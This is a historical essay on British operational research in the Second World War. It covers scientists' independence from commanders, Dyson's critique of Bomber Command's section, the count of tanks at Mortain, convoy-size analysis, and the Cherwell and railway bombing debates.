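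Sending a report outside was much harder. The author first sent the draft to the branch most concerned, proposed a list of recipients, and asked the branch to draft a covering letter. Once they had agreed on the wording, both documents went to the commander-in-chief or, in his absence, the senior air staff officer. The section could make copies only after he approved. Larnder thought a covering letter from the air staff would usually give the findings more weight. If the letter did not generally support them, the section had to conclude that it had failed to convince its own Command.

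Larnder gave an example of what might have to change. If an investigation revealed both the best way to use a piece of equipment and that the Command had consistently used it poorly, he thought other Commands should learn the best method, but that telling them about the poor use would do no good. The section should therefore rewrite the report so that nobody outside could tell that the Command had made the mistake.

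A case from early 1942 shows what such a rule could conceal. The section compared the average ranges at which squadrons' radars detected their targets, and found that No. 502 Squadron's performed considerably worse than the rest. It was the only squadron properly trained for night patrols over the Bay of Biscay, yet its results had been disappointing. Within six weeks the Command withdrew the squadron to fit new equipment. Larnder's later rule would have let the section tell other Commands what range to expect from a good radar, but not that well-trained crews had been flying with a bad one. The second fact would have given those Commands a much stronger reason to check their own aircraft.

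In 1941 Blackett had wanted reports on operations to circulate widely, even to the aircrews, unless secrecy prevented it. Larnder allowed the Command's reputation, as well as secrecy, to limit what outsiders learned. A commander could effectively restrict a report to a short list of readers, because the Operational Research Centre in London could not overrule him.

The rule was still sensible for a section that depended on one commander's goodwill. If any criticism might have reached a rival Command or the Air Ministry, officers would have had a strong reason to keep records from the scientists, and there would have been fewer honest reports to circulate. But the rule hurt the other Commands, which had not agreed to it. Larnder's memorandum gave them no way to learn about a mistake if whoever made it preferred to keep it quiet.

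### Rank and uniform

The head of a section in Britain was normally a Principal Scientific Officer, a civil service grade equivalent to a wing commander. That made him junior to the heads of the air staff branches whose work he might criticise. His title of scientific adviser and his access to the commander-in-chief partly compensated for this, and near the end of the war section heads received the honorary rank of group captain. Most operational researchers thought they should have the same rank as the officers they dealt with.

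The analysts had reason to think that rank affected whether people heeded good information. In the early months of the war, the first filterers of radar reports at Stanmore were non-commissioned officers, who often lacked the prestige to deal with the staff at the radar stations. Fighter Command's own section recommended giving filterers commissions, and the Command agreed.

Opinion was divided on whether the scientists should join the RAF. Those who wanted them to remain civilians usually argued that this preserved their impartiality. The head of Fighter Command's section disagreed, arguing that senior officers would usually listen to an expert who knew his job, whether or not he wore a uniform. Joining would also have settled tiresome problems of pay, transport and compensation for injuries. Impartiality probably depended more on who controlled a scientist's career than on what he wore,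 although joining the RAF would have changed both.

Overseas, the scientists wore uniform and held honorary commissions. Most of them thought this made it easier to move around, especially near the fighting. People in Egypt and India were not used to professional men in civilian clothes doing an officer's work, and there was always some risk of capture. The head of the Mediterranean section disagreed. He said the uniform gave scientists none of its supposed privileges or safeguards and made it harder to talk to the lower ranks as equals. This was a drawback because a mechanic or gunner might know why a device kept failing but be reluctant to tell an officer.

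Scientists in either kind of dress could cause offence by not knowing military manners, and the Air Ministry thought they needed a short course in them. Blackett had less to learn. According to a review published by the Naval Submarine League, he was unusual among the professors who advised the British forces because he had fought at Jutland in the First World War.

### Why officers believed the advice

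The scientists rarely, if ever, did more than advise, and staff officers kept the responsibility for deciding. An officer could therefore accept all or part of a recommendation without giving up any authority. Coastal Command's section found, for example, that radar operators were most efficient about a quarter of an hour into a watch and much less efficient after 40 minutes. Psychologists at Cambridge independently reached a similar conclusion, and both groups recommended watches of no more than half an hour. The Command, whose watches had averaged well over an hour, settled on 45 minutes.

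The historian William Thomas gives a broader explanation in *The heuristics of war* (2007). He argues that officers already had technically sophisticated ways of planning operations, and that the scientists studied these methods with the same critical discipline they had applied to their own research, rather than trying to replace them. In *Negotiating Expertise*, an essay for CASTAC's blog on the anthropology of science, he cites a 1953 lecture in which Blackett denied that operational research meant a bright scientist telling the experts, meaning the officers, what to do. Blackett described scientists who had "soaked themselves in the atmosphere of an operational command".

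If Thomas is right, officers could usually judge for themselves whether the scientists' work had helped, even if they could not follow every step. The scientists worked out the reasons behind existing practice, checked whether those reasons were consistent, and collected evidence on whether they were true. The dispute over aiming at U-boats fits this account. Walton reports that crews claimed smaller errors in combat than they achieved in exercises. An officer needed no statistics to find this suspicious, since few people aim better under fire.

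In *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*, Thomas extends the argument to mathematicians who worked further from the fighting. One American group compared eight .50-calibre guns with four 20-millimetre guns for a fighter attacking a bomber from behind. Nobody knew exactly how accurate the guns would be or how much damage a bomber could survive, so experienced officers supplied ranges that almost certainly included the true values. The group calculated the outcome under five different assumptions about the bomber's vulnerability. The .50-calibre guns did better under four, and the 20-millimetre guns had a 20 per cent advantage under the fifth.

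The result was inconclusive, but the officers learned from it which facts they still needed. It also used their own estimates, so they could hardly dismiss it as an outsider's theory. They were less interested when the mathematicians asked them to think about a problem in a new way. For a large study of how to use the B-29 bomber, the same organisation proposed flight tests, experiments with models, and broader analysis at Princeton to connect the results. The air force leaders supported the flight tests and eventually the models, but had no interest in the broader analysis. Thomas's account helps explain why some advice was easy to accept, but it does not show that the rest was less valuable.

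Some evidence fits his thesis less well. The Air Ministry says that the early analyses at Coastal Command often directly contradicted RAF doctrine and the staff's beliefs. Blackett's 1941 paper was not especially deferential either. It suggested that numerical thinking could help to avoid "running the war by gusts of emotion". But Blackett also wrote that a scientist very often found that the common-sense view was correct, and could then give officers more confidence in it. Most of the conflicts were about how to achieve something both sides wanted, such as sinking U-boats. The scientists could challenge a tactic without challenging the officer's purpose, which probably made disagreement easier to accept.

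Air Vice-Marshal Donald Bennett complained that scientists tended to have "preconceived ideas" and then set out to prove them, right or wrong. The Air Ministry presents him as one of the few officers who thought this. His complaint still deserves an answer, because a scientist who has publicly backed a device or a theory may well look harder for evidence in its favour. Being a civilian did not guard against this bias, but Larnder's rule about attaching the branches' comments gave some protection, since officers who disagreed could point out what the author had overlooked.

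The commanders were much warmer about operational research. Harris wrote that fighting a modern war without it would be "unthinkable", and Slessor called it "absolutely essential" to a modern air force in war or peace. Douglas and Sir Trafford Leigh-Mallory also wanted it to continue after the war. Slessor's praise is more useful because he also described the limits of operational research. He thought "strategy by slide rule" could supplement an officer's judgment but never replace it, since the officer's training taught him how men react to fear, fatigue and discomfort.

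Harris thought scientists were most useful when they shared the life of the Command, and that short attachments could never work as well. He saw this arrangement throughout his time at Bomber Command, so his opinion carries some weight. But if Dickins told Harris only welcome news, as Dyson also alleged in an interview for Web of Stories, his praise may show only that he found his adviser agreeable.

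Commanders' actions during the war are better evidence than what they wrote afterwards. Dowding asked to keep a team he had seen at work, and Douglas insisted that it answer to him. According to the International Churchill Society, when Blackett left Anti-Aircraft Command for Coastal Command, General Pile lamented that they had stolen his "magician". Pile was losing Blackett and had nothing to gain by flattering him.

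## Independence and unwelcome findings

Dyson thought that Dickins told Harris only what Harris wanted to hear. Randall Wakelam, who later read Bomber Command's files, found that Harris took scientific advice and acted on it.

An adviser can be independent in one respect and dependent in another. He may hesitate to criticise whoever employs him. Even if he has a separate employer, the commander may be able to have him dismissed, or may stop seeing him. An adviser who can afford to resign has less to fear from either. He also needs some freedom to choose his problems, because a commander can avoid an unwelcome answer by never asking the question. And if nobody outside the headquarters sees the findings, the commander can ignore them without consequences for himself.

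### Dyson's case against Dickins

The argument in Dyson's memoir has roughly five steps:

1. The section existed to give senior officers independent advice, which sometimes meant telling them that they were wrong.
2. A commander may resent such advice, so whoever gives it needs some protection.
3. Blackett's fame, safe university post and naval past protected him.
4. Dickins, a civil servant, could not threaten to resign. Harris had no respect for him, and his career depended on pleasing Harris.
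5. Dickins therefore gave Harris information rather than advice, and never seriously questioned his tactics or strategy.

Dyson had been harsher in a 1998 Web of Stories interview, *The people at Operations Research in Bomber Command*, where he called Dickins "spineless" and said that the Command kept out people of Blackett's calibre. If it did, Harris did not start the practice, since Dickins took charge of the section five months before Harris arrived.

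The claim about Dickins's career also needs more support than Dyson gives it. The Ministry of Aircraft Production, rather than the RAF, employed the scientists so that their advice would be independent. Dyson does not explain how Harris could have harmed a civil servant who worked for another ministry, though a complaint might have been enough. Harris could also have stopped seeing Dickins, and the section would then have lost most of its influence. If Dyson is right about Dickins, a separate employer was not enough to protect him.

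The threat to resign also works only if the commander wants to keep the adviser. General Pile was sorry to lose Blackett, but a commander who found his adviser a nuisance might have been glad to see him go.

### Whether experience helped crews survive

The Command told its crews that they would be safer after their first few operations. This mattered for morale, because only about a quarter of crews survived a full tour of 30. Dyson tested the claim with the method he had used for Monica, the tail-warning radar, and compared experienced and inexperienced crews on the same operations. He concluded that experience did not reduce losses, but the Command never accepted this.

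Crews would understandably have believed that experience protected them even if it made no difference. If every operation carried the same 4.5 per cent risk, about 25 crews in every 100 would finish their tour. About 21 would be lost in their first five operations, but only six or seven in their last five, because few crews would be left by then. People on the squadron would therefore see mostly new crews disappear.

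Dyson calls the Command's view official dogma, but his own section had supported it. According to the Air Ministry's history, the section surveyed Halifax pilots after heavy losses in the autumn of 1942 and counted how many preliminary trips the missing pilots had made, either as second pilot or on beginners' operations. Those with fewer than three had lasted about two operations against main targets, while those with six had lasted about eight. The Command then gave all its Halifax pilots more practice before they captained an aircraft on a major raid. Later reports for two bomber groups again identified inexperience as the main contributor to losses.

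Dyson's comparison was better designed than the Halifax survey, which counted only missing pilots and so left out every beginner who was still alive. The survey would also mislead if the two sets of pilots had joined at different times, since a pilot who had arrived two weeks earlier could not have a long record, however good he was. But Dyson gives no figures, so readers cannot tell how small a benefit he could have detected.

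Both findings may be right. A few easy trips may have prepared a pilot for his first serious raid, while his twentieth raid was no safer than his tenth. The same section had told the staff that experience mattered, so when they doubted Dyson's result, they were not necessarily refusing to hear bad news.

### Gun turrets and escape hatches

Dyson and his superior, Smeed, thought the Command should remove two gun turrets from every bomber and cut the crew from seven to five. Dyson thought the turrets were useless because the gunners rarely saw the fighters that shot them down. The two men expected that removing the turrets' weight and drag would make a bomber 50 miles an hour faster, so it would spend much less time over Germany. Even if the Germans had kept shooting down just as many bombers, each would have carried two fewer men, a reduction of 29 per cent.

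This was a good case for a trial, though not for removing the turrets from every bomber at once. Gunners were also lookouts, and German pilots might have attacked more boldly once they knew nobody could shoot back. The Command could have removed the turrets from the bombers in a few squadrons and used Dyson's method to compare their losses with those of similar aircraft on the same raids.

Dyson says that Dickins never had the courage to press the idea on Harris, and that Harris might even have listened if Dickins had. This fits awkwardly with the rest of Dyson's argument. If Harris might have listened, Dickins's main problem was timidity, and a safer job might not have made him bolder.

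The section did make a milder proposal. It studied how much ammunition gunners used and found that 2,000 rounds in the rear turret were enough for 99 per cent of combats, although there was room for 10,000. It recommended carrying 3,000. Leaving the other 7,000 behind would save about 400 pounds, since a heavy bomber's full load of 18,000 rounds weighed just over 1,000 pounds. The proposal was useful and did not require anyone to question whether the bomber needed the turret.

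Dyson's friend Mike O'Loughlin had a similar dispute over escape hatches. In another part of the 1998 interview, *Problems in bombing policy and aircraft design*, Dyson says that about 12 per cent of British crewmen bailed out of shot-down bombers, compared with about half of the Americans. He blames small hatches for nearly all the difference. But the Americans flew by day and in different aircraft, so the comparison is rough.

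The section had better figures from bombers that all flew at night. Eleven per cent of missing Lancaster crewmen survived as prisoners, compared with 17 per cent for Stirlings and 29 per cent for Halifaxes. With crews of seven, that is about 0.8 survivors per lost Lancaster and two per lost Halifax. The section thought the Lancaster's narrow fuselage and poor rear hatch were partly to blame, but that the aircraft might also be more likely to break up in the air. It suggested fitting an escape hatch in the rear floor and redesigning the other hatches so that they would not jam.

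The section formally raised this problem and proposed specific remedies. By Dyson's account, nobody enlarged the hatches before the war ended. A bolder chief might have pushed harder, but even after the Command demanded the nitrogen system for fuel tanks, it took a year to reach a single aircraft. Some advice failed because the aircraft industry was slow or had other priorities.

### The guns that fired upwards

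Dyson's third example is Schräge Musik, the German night fighters' upward-firing guns. He believed they destroyed thousands of bombers and that the section learned of them too late to find a counter.

Dyson was less certain about the date than this suggests. In *Failure to provide defence for pilots* (1998), he said the section discovered the guns only after the war. Either way, he may not have known everything his colleagues knew, because he worked on statistics while another group examined damage to returning bombers.

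He also said the failure was "our own stupidity" and not the Command's fault. That seems fair, but it means the guns don't support his case against Dickins. If the section did not know about them, even Blackett could not have warned Harris. The failure was in the section's investigation, and greater security for its head would not have prevented it.

More contact with the squadrons might have helped. Dyson says that the Command disliked civilians wandering around its bases, so most of the junior staff stayed in their offices. One exception, Sebastian Pease, was an expert on the G-H navigation system and spent most of his time with the crews who used it. The section also attached scientific observers to some of the bomber groups. But few of the men who survived an attack from below had seen what hit them, so the analysts might not have learned the cause even if they had asked the right people.

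### What Harris's files contain

Wakelam relies on minutes, the short notes that officers added to a file as a report went round the headquarters. These let him trace advice from the scientists to Harris and see who agreed with it.

His best example is a July 1942 report on twelve attacks on Essen. The scientists argued that only the most determined crews were fighting through to the target, and that the battering these crews received discouraged weaker ones from following. This reflected badly on the Command, but the chief navigation officer called the report most constructive, and the officer in charge of operations wrote that it proved the "inefficacy of our present methods". Harris had it sent to the groups, with orders to study it and use it to brief crews before the next attack on Essen.

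In January 1943 the scientists reported that even expert crews sometimes failed to find the target. They recommended changes to the bomb aimer's compartment and to the selection and training of bomb aimers. Harris told his deputy, Sir Robert Saundby, to fix the technical problems. Dyson's claim that Dickins never told Harris what he was doing wrong is therefore too strong, though Dyson joined only that July and may not have known about either report.

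A third case is less favourable to Harris. In February 1944 Dickins gave Saundby a study proposing new tactics against night fighters. The section wanted the Command to split its bombers into smaller forces or send them by widely separated routes, stop dropping markers along the way, and make more diversionary attacks. A committee endorsed the study, Harris agreed on 25 February, and the new tactics went out to the groups on 22 March.

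Six weeks was fairly quick for a large headquarters. But according to the Air Ministry, the scientists had long worried about the repetitive attacks, and the headquarters had not wanted to change until it was satisfied that the old tactics no longer worked. Harris ordered the change only after several bad losses. Even then, the Command did not use the new tactics against Berlin on 24 March or Nuremberg on 30 March. By Dyson's figures, it lost 166 bombers on those two nights. Wakelam accepts that following the advice might have saved many of the men sent to Nuremberg.

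The scientists were also partly responsible for the delay. They plotted each raid on a map, but until early 1944 they left out the movements of the German fighters, which they knew from intercepted radio messages. The Air Ministry thought the scientists would probably have found the cause of the rising losses sooner if they had included the fighters' movements.

Scientific support for what Harris already wanted is weaker evidence of independence. At the end of 1943 he hoped to limit his bombers' part in the invasion of France, and he told Saundby in advance that the assessment should emphasise how badly heavy bombers did against small targets. The section's figures supported him. They may well have been right, but this episode doesn't show whether Dickins would have stood up to Harris if the figures had contradicted him.

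### How far each account can be trusted

Wakelam first argued in his doctoral thesis, *Operational research in RAF Bomber Command, 1941-1945 (Britain)* (2006), that Harris and his senior officers relied on the scientists for many important decisions. The military historian Terry Copp also writes in *Bomber Command Strategy* (2017) that Harris relied on the section throughout the war, but Copp supervised Wakelam's thesis, so his account is not much of an independent check.

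According to Gordon's review of *The Science of Bombing*, Wakelam's book on the section, Wakelam admits that he began with a low opinion of operational research. But Gordon thinks he relied too heavily on a history of the section that Dickins signed after the war. In one chapter, 21 of the first 30 notes refer to it. Wakelam (2020), in *Harris's Scientists*, describes this history as the scientists' own account of their mandate, work and contributions. It is also Wakelam's source for the claim that Harris "always welcomed" advice he had not asked for. Dyson accused Dickins of never giving such advice, so Dickins was not a neutral witness.

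The minutes are much better evidence, because officers wrote them at the time and for a practical purpose. They show that Harris read critical reports and ordered people to act on them. But they cover only what the scientists put in writing. If Dickins decided that a finding was not worth a quarrel, there would be no minute about it. Bomber Command's analysts had a similar gap in their evidence when they tried to learn about losses from the crews who came home.

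Dyson can fill part of this gap, because he knew which ideas the junior staff wanted their chief to take up, such as removing the turrets. But he had little chance to see Dickins with Harris. He also wrote long afterwards, knowing how badly the attacks on Berlin had gone, which may have made Dickins's caution look worse than it did in 1943.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Harris accepted criticism of how his crews found their targets and avoided fighters, sometimes promptly and sometimes after damaging delays. But none of the examples in Wakelam's article shows Dickins opposing something Harris was strongly committed to. Dyson's narrower complaint therefore still stands, although Dickins may have held back because of his temperament, his job, or his view of what a scientist in a headquarters was for. The section did not study which kinds of target the Command should attack,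 so the largest question about the bombing never properly came up between Dickins and Harris.

### Counting tanks in Normandy

The British army's operational research section in Normandy could be blunt about the air force because the air force did not control it. Copp writes that Basil Schonland, the army's scientific adviser there, set conditions before he took the job. He wanted the section to do less technical work and more study of the fighting, and he wanted his pick of the army's operational researchers. Like Blackett, he was an established physicist and could have turned the job down.

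In August 1944 German tanks counterattacked near Mortain, trying to cut off the American forces that had broken out to the south. Pilots of British Typhoons, fighter-bombers armed with rockets, attacked them and claimed to have destroyed 89 tanks and damaged another 56. The RAF called the day "The Day of the Typhoon".

When the Germans retreated, the army's researchers and a rival team from the air force each went to inspect what was left behind. The army team spent eight days searching the roads and lanes, and borrowed a light aircraft to check for anything they had missed. They examined each tank to find out what had stopped it.

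| Tanks at Mortain | Number |
|---|---|
| Pilots' claims of tanks destroyed | 89 |
| Tanks that the army section found | 43 |
| Destroyed by American ground forces | 19 |
| Hit by rockets | 7 |
| Disabled by American bombs | 2 |
| Abandoned without a mark | 7 |
| Destroyed by their own crews | 4 |
| Cause unknown | 3 |

The causes add up to 42, and Copp does not account for the remaining tank, but this makes little difference. Even if aircraft deserved credit for every tank that American ground forces had not definitely destroyed, including those abandoned by their crews, the total would be only 24, little more than a quarter of the claim.

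The count may be incomplete because the Germans could have towed some wrecks away before the researchers arrived. But they would have had to remove dozens of tanks while retreating. Schonland remarked that unless there were fairies in Normandy who could do this, it was time to accept the evidence. The pilots had probably made honest mistakes. Several might have attacked the same tank, and smoke or a near miss could easily look like a kill from a fast aircraft under fire.

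The report outraged the headquarters of the Second Tactical Air Force, which controlled the Typhoons. In a written reply attached to the report, the air force accepted "the factual side of the report" but said it would be wrong to use the data to recommend changes in weapons, tactics or doctrine. This was odd, since a headquarters mainly wants such facts to decide what to change.

The air force already had reason to doubt the claims. In a study completed that June, researchers had found that average pilots, in the best conditions, were lucky to put their rockets inside a circle 150 yards across. The army section added a count that the air force could not keep to itself. Under the rules that Larnder wrote for Coastal Command, a report this embarrassing might never have left the headquarters.

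The army had a stake in the result too. It was arguing with the air force about how well aircraft supported its troops, and a low count helped its case. The researchers' other work makes deliberate bias less likely, because they criticized the army just as severely. When they studied an artillery bombardment in a Canadian attack on the Breskens Pocket, a German-held area on the Scheldt estuary, they found errors far greater than anyone had suspected. The senior artillery officer at First Canadian Army was keen to use operational research, and the team worked closely with his headquarters until the end of the war.

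After Mortain, both teams moved to the battlefield around Falaise, where the army researchers found that bombs or rockets had hit only 11 of the 171 armoured vehicles they examined. Aircraft had done much better against trucks and other unarmoured vehicles, destroying about a third of them with gunfire. Schonland then negotiated an agreement with the air force to investigate such attacks together.

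The two services produced four joint reports and did not disagree about the evidence. In one, they calculated that pilots would have to fire 350 rockets, over 44 sorties, for an even chance of hitting a small gun position. If every rocket had the same chance, about one in 500 would hit. They concluded that rocket attacks near the front were most useful for frightening the enemy and encouraging Allied infantry. Either service would have found the joint reports harder to dismiss, but the air force agreed to them only after the army had published a count without the air force's permission.

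### Who chose the problems

Blackett thought operational researchers had their biggest successes when they found their own problems. Bomber Command's record partly supports this view. Its operational research section could start an investigation itself or take a request from the air staff, and the idea of using the Oboe radar system to mark targets for the whole bomber force came from Dickins. The section later estimated that raids using Oboe in the first half of 1943 were at least three times as effective as raids led by the Command's specialist target-markers before they had it.

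But the staff also asked good questions. Soon after the section formed, they asked it to find out whether bombers would be safer if they arrived close together, which was among the most important problems it ever worked on. The scientists recommended at least 50 an hour on dark nights and 80 when the moon was high. The headquarters ordered raids on this scale with some trepidation, and by the end of the war the bombers were arriving ten times as densely.

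The stronger reason for letting scientists choose what to study is that some questions will occur to nobody else, or will be too awkward for anyone else to ask. Wakelam's method could easily miss these. According to Gordon, Wakelam judges the section by a sequence that starts when the commander or his staff define a problem and ends when they carry out the scientists' solution. A section could do well by that standard without ever studying anything its commander wanted to avoid.

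The army's researchers in Normandy had plenty of freedom because at first nobody at Second Army's headquarters was interested in them. They drove to the front, looked around, and listed problems: finding enemy mortars, learning what had knocked out tanks, improving the infantry's anti-tank weapon, and dealing with dust and mud. They finished only the first two. The air force took over the work on dust, the weapons staff took over the anti-tank trials, and the army changed its plans too often for a careful study of muddy roads to be worthwhile.

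Their most influential early study was not on the list. On 7 July heavy bombers attacked Caen, and everyone who saw the attack was awestruck. Michael Swann and H. A. Sargeaunt decided on their own to find out what it had achieved. Their report concluded, in diplomatic terms, that it had made little difference to the next day's battle. Schonland took the report to Montgomery's chief of staff, and the section received orders to study every later heavy bomber attack in support of the army, so that the army would have its own assessment.

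The army's section in Italy had no one like Schonland. It wrote fifteen reports, twelve of them on artillery, but had no way of getting local commanders to act on them. One of its members blamed the lack of a powerful sponsor and said the section had taken on work rather haphazardly.

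## Tactical advice and strategic decisions

Bomber Command's scientists could advise Harris on how to get more bombers to Essen, but the War Cabinet had to decide whether Britain should put so much of its effort into bombing German cities. Advisers can suggest how to do a task better without questioning its purpose, but to advise on whether to do it at all, they have to compare it with other uses of the same people and aircraft, some of which may belong to another commander. As Phillip Meilinger notes in Air & Space Forces Magazine, knowing how to destroy a factory did not mean that an air force should destroy it.

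Analysts can use figures to settle some questions of this second kind if everyone agrees on the aim. According to Naval Gazing's *Anti-Submarine Warfare* (2018), a merchant ship that fired back at a level bomber cut its chance of being sunk from 25 per cent to 10 per cent. The ships' expensive anti-aircraft guns had looked like a waste because they shot down the attacker in only 4 per cent of attacks. Nobody could reasonably object when analysts counted ships instead of aircraft, since the guns were there to save ships.

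### Convoy size

U-boats were causing severe merchant shipping losses in the autumn of 1942, and Blackett's group at the Admiralty looked for a way to reduce them without more aircraft. The Admiralty believed that large convoys were more dangerous than small ones. It preferred convoys of about 40 ships and allowed no more than 60. It also had a rule, whose origin nobody seemed to know, that a convoy of N merchant ships needed at least 3 + N/10 escorts. This gave large convoys fewer escorts per ship, which made little sense if they were more dangerous.

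The group compared losses over the previous two years. Weapons and Warfare reports that convoys of fewer than 40 ships averaged 32 ships and lost 2.5 per cent of them, while larger convoys averaged 54 and lost 1.1 per cent. That is about 0.8 ships lost per small convoy and 0.6 per large one.

The difference might have had another cause, such as large convoys taking safer routes. Blackett also knew that the Admiralty would be reluctant to change, so the group spent several weeks looking for an explanation, partly in what captured U-boat crews had said. It concluded that a merchant ship's chance of being sunk was roughly s × q × k/N, where:

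- s is the chance that U-boats sighted the convoy, which was nearly the same for large and small convoys;
- q is the chance that a U-boat then got past the escorts, which depended on the number of escorts per mile of perimeter;
- k is the number of ships it sank once inside, which did not depend on the convoy's size because there were always more than enough targets.

If the escorts are equally dense, doubling N therefore halves the risk to each ship.

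Large convoys also need fewer escorts per ship to keep the screen equally dense. Escorts guard the edge of the area the merchant ships fill, and the edge grows only as the square root of the area. A convoy of 60 has three times the area of a convoy of 20 but only about 1.7 times the perimeter. Under the Admiralty's rule, the smaller convoy got five escorts and the larger one nine, slightly more than the roughly 8.7 it needed to be equally well guarded. So by the Admiralty's own standard, each ship in the larger convoy faced about a third of the risk. If the navy combined three convoys of 20 and kept all 15 escorts, the screen would also be much denser. McCue says that another analyst supplied this geometry only after Blackett had found the pattern in the records.

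American naval analysts found a similar pattern in 114 transatlantic convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943 (*Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*). The last column below is a rough calculation for a convoy in the middle of each range.

| Merchant ships in convoy | Average escorts | Ships sunk per convoy | Approximate share sunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 6.5 | 0.9 | 4.5% |
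| 30–49 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 2.5% |
| 50–69 | 6.8 | 1.0 | 1.7% |

The large convoys had hardly any more escorts than the small ones, so their screens were thinner, yet they lost about the same number of ships.

These figures leave out stragglers, the ships that fell behind their convoys. U-boats sank 160 ships in all, so about 50 were probably stragglers, and large convoys might have produced more of them. The analysts thought this effect was small because most ships straggled after an engine failure or a similar problem unrelated to convoy size. U-boats could also detect a large convoy from farther away, mainly because at least one ship was usually making smoke. The analysts estimated that this range grew roughly as the cube root of the number of ships. Going from 32 ships to 54 would then increase it by about a fifth, but the number of convoys at sea would fall by about two-fifths.

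The practical objections were more serious. Merchant ships kept radio silence and passed visual signals from one to the next, which worked badly in a large formation. Large convoys were slower and harder to turn. They also crowded the ports, and ships waited longer for the next convoy to sail. In the analysts' example, a ship in 30-ship convoys spends 10 days at sea and 15 in port, while a ship in 90-ship convoys spends 20 in port. Each trip takes 30 days instead of 25, so the fleet carries about a sixth less cargo. Such a delay would be justified only if U-boats were otherwise likely to sink a comparable share of the ships.

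Before he made his recommendation, Blackett asked himself what size of convoy he would choose if his own children had to cross the Atlantic. After "some weeks of earnest argument", the Admiralty issued new orders in the spring of 1943, and convoys of up to 100 ships were soon crossing.

Recent experience could easily have made officers doubt him. In February, twenty U-boats had attacked convoy SC 118, which began with 63 ships and ten escorts. They sank thirteen ships, according to *The Battle of the Atlantic*, a chapter of the official naval history. But this was one convoy in a two-year record, and the navy needed to reduce total losses, even if the occasional disaster was larger.

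McCue says that losses fell dramatically after the change. Larger convoys probably helped, but they do not explain the turning point of the campaign. Convoy ONS 5 had only 42 ships, yet its escorts inflicted such heavy losses on the U-boats that Dönitz broke off his attack in May 1943. By then the escorts had better radar and help from special support groups, and more long-range aircraft were available.

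### The 1942 dispute over bombing German housing

On 30 March 1942 Lord Cherwell sent Churchill a short minute on what Britain could achieve by bombing German homes. Cherwell, formerly Frederick Lindemann, was an Oxford physicist and the prime minister's personal scientific adviser. According to Time.Graphics' *The Cherwell Memorandum*, the government was then debating whether to expand the bombing or give more of the RAF's resources to the army and navy. His calculation had four steps:

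1. In German raids on British towns, each ton of bombs that fell on a built-up area had made 100 to 200 people homeless.
2. A British bomber flew about 14 operations in its lifetime and would carry about 3 tons on each, or roughly 40 tons in all.
3. British factories would deliver about 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943.
4. If half of their total load fell on Germany's 58 largest towns, those towns would receive about 200,000 tons.

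This was enough to make 20 to 40 million people homeless, and only about 22 million lived in the 58 towns. Cherwell had little doubt that this would break the people's spirit. C. P. Snow's *Science and Government* (1961) made the dispute famous. In a passage quoted on justquotes, Snow describes the claim as being that bombers could destroy half the houses in every town with more than 50,000 people, but in the minute Cherwell counted people made homeless, in towns of more than 100,000.

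Tizard mainly disputed the numbers in Cherwell's calculation. He expected about 7,000 bombers instead of 10,000, and thought that only a quarter of the bombs would land on target. These two changes alone reduce Cherwell's estimate from 200,000 tons to 70,000. Blackett pointed out that Cherwell had also wrongly assumed that every bomber delivered by mid-1943 would have dropped its whole lifetime's load by then, although one that left the factory in May would hardly have started. Tizard put the likely total at about 50,000 tons.

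Some of the best evidence for Tizard's view of accuracy came from Cherwell's own office. In 1941 Cherwell asked for a study of photographs taken on night raids that June and July. According to the Air Ministry, the Prime Minister's Statistical Section, which he ran, found that only about a quarter of the bombers that claimed to have attacked their targets had done so. Radio and radar aids later improved accuracy greatly. According to Meilinger in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the share of bombs that fell within three miles of the target rose from under a quarter in early 1942 to 95 per cent in the war's last stage. But Cherwell's estimate covered only the fifteen months after he made it.

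According to Snow, Tizard thought the estimate was five times too high, Blackett thought six, and the survey of bomb damage after the war showed it was ten times too high. Snow doesn't explain how the last figure was calculated, but the United States Strategic Bombing Survey also supports the critics. Its investigators estimated that bombing made about 7.5 million Germans homeless and destroyed or badly damaged about a fifth of the country's homes, but this took until 1945 and far more than 200,000 tons of bombs. Morale fell, but most people kept working. The campaign also made Germany use many fighters, guns and men to defend its cities, which might have partly justified it.

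The critics lost partly because Cherwell was defending a policy that already existed. On 14 February, six weeks before his minute, the Air Ministry had ordered Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers, and factories were already building the heavy bombers. Tizard could show that bombing would achieve less than Cherwell promised, but Churchill had no other way to attack Germany directly on a large scale.

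Cherwell was also much closer to Churchill. According to the Centre for Scientific Archives' catalogue of Cherwell's papers, Churchill kept the Statistical Section as an independent department outside the normal machinery of government. Cherwell could therefore give Churchill a figure without first persuading the scientists in other departments. Tizard had helped Cherwell get his Oxford chair in 1919, but they had quarrelled over air defence in the 1930s, and Churchill could easily have taken Tizard's objections as part of that feud. Blackett worked for the Admiralty, which wanted long-range bombers for the U-boat war, so airmen could dismiss him as the navy's advocate.

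### The plan to bomb the railways

In 1944 the Allies feared that German reinforcements would reach Normandy quickly and drive the invading armies back into the sea. Zuckerman had studied the effects of air attacks on the railways of Sicily and Italy, and thought bombers could stop the reinforcements from arriving so quickly. He wanted them to attack a few large railway centres over a long period instead of many bridges, signal boxes and embankments shortly before the landings. The centres contained repair shops, locomotives and rolling stock, so damage there would affect trains across the network. He and a group of railway experts approved between 70 and 80 targets in northern France, Belgium and north-west Germany. They predicted that the attacks would delay about nine German divisions by at least a week.

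The British and American heavy bomber forces objected because they wanted to keep attacking German industry. The War Office and some of the Air Staff doubted that the damage would stop the reinforcements. The Enemy Objectives Unit, made up of civilian economists and lawyers who advised the Eighth Air Force, preferred to attack oil, because the German army could not fight without fuel. The British and American experts looked at the same data and reached opposite conclusions. Churchill and other ministers feared that the raids would kill so many civilians that France would never forgive Britain.

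Part of the disagreement was about time. Oil might have been the better target for winning the war, but German forces could keep moving for a while on their existing fuel, and the invasion was only months away. Eisenhower, the supreme commander, chose the railways in March 1944 because they seemed to offer quicker results.

The War Cabinet argued about French casualties until early May. It agreed to the railway bombing after bombers had shown that they could hit railway targets in towns accurately enough to limit the deaths, and after reports of growing chaos on the French and Belgian railways. The early raids were also a useful test of the advice from Bomber Command's section, which had been pessimistic about using heavy bombers against small targets.

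German records of delayed divisions support Zuckerman's forecast, and the Air Ministry's history concludes that they justified his plan. But the records cannot show that the railways were a better target than oil, and they cannot separate the effect of bombing railway centres from that of other attacks. Before the landings, Allied aircraft also cut the bridges over the Seine, which Zuckerman had considered poor targets, and the French Resistance sabotaged railway lines.

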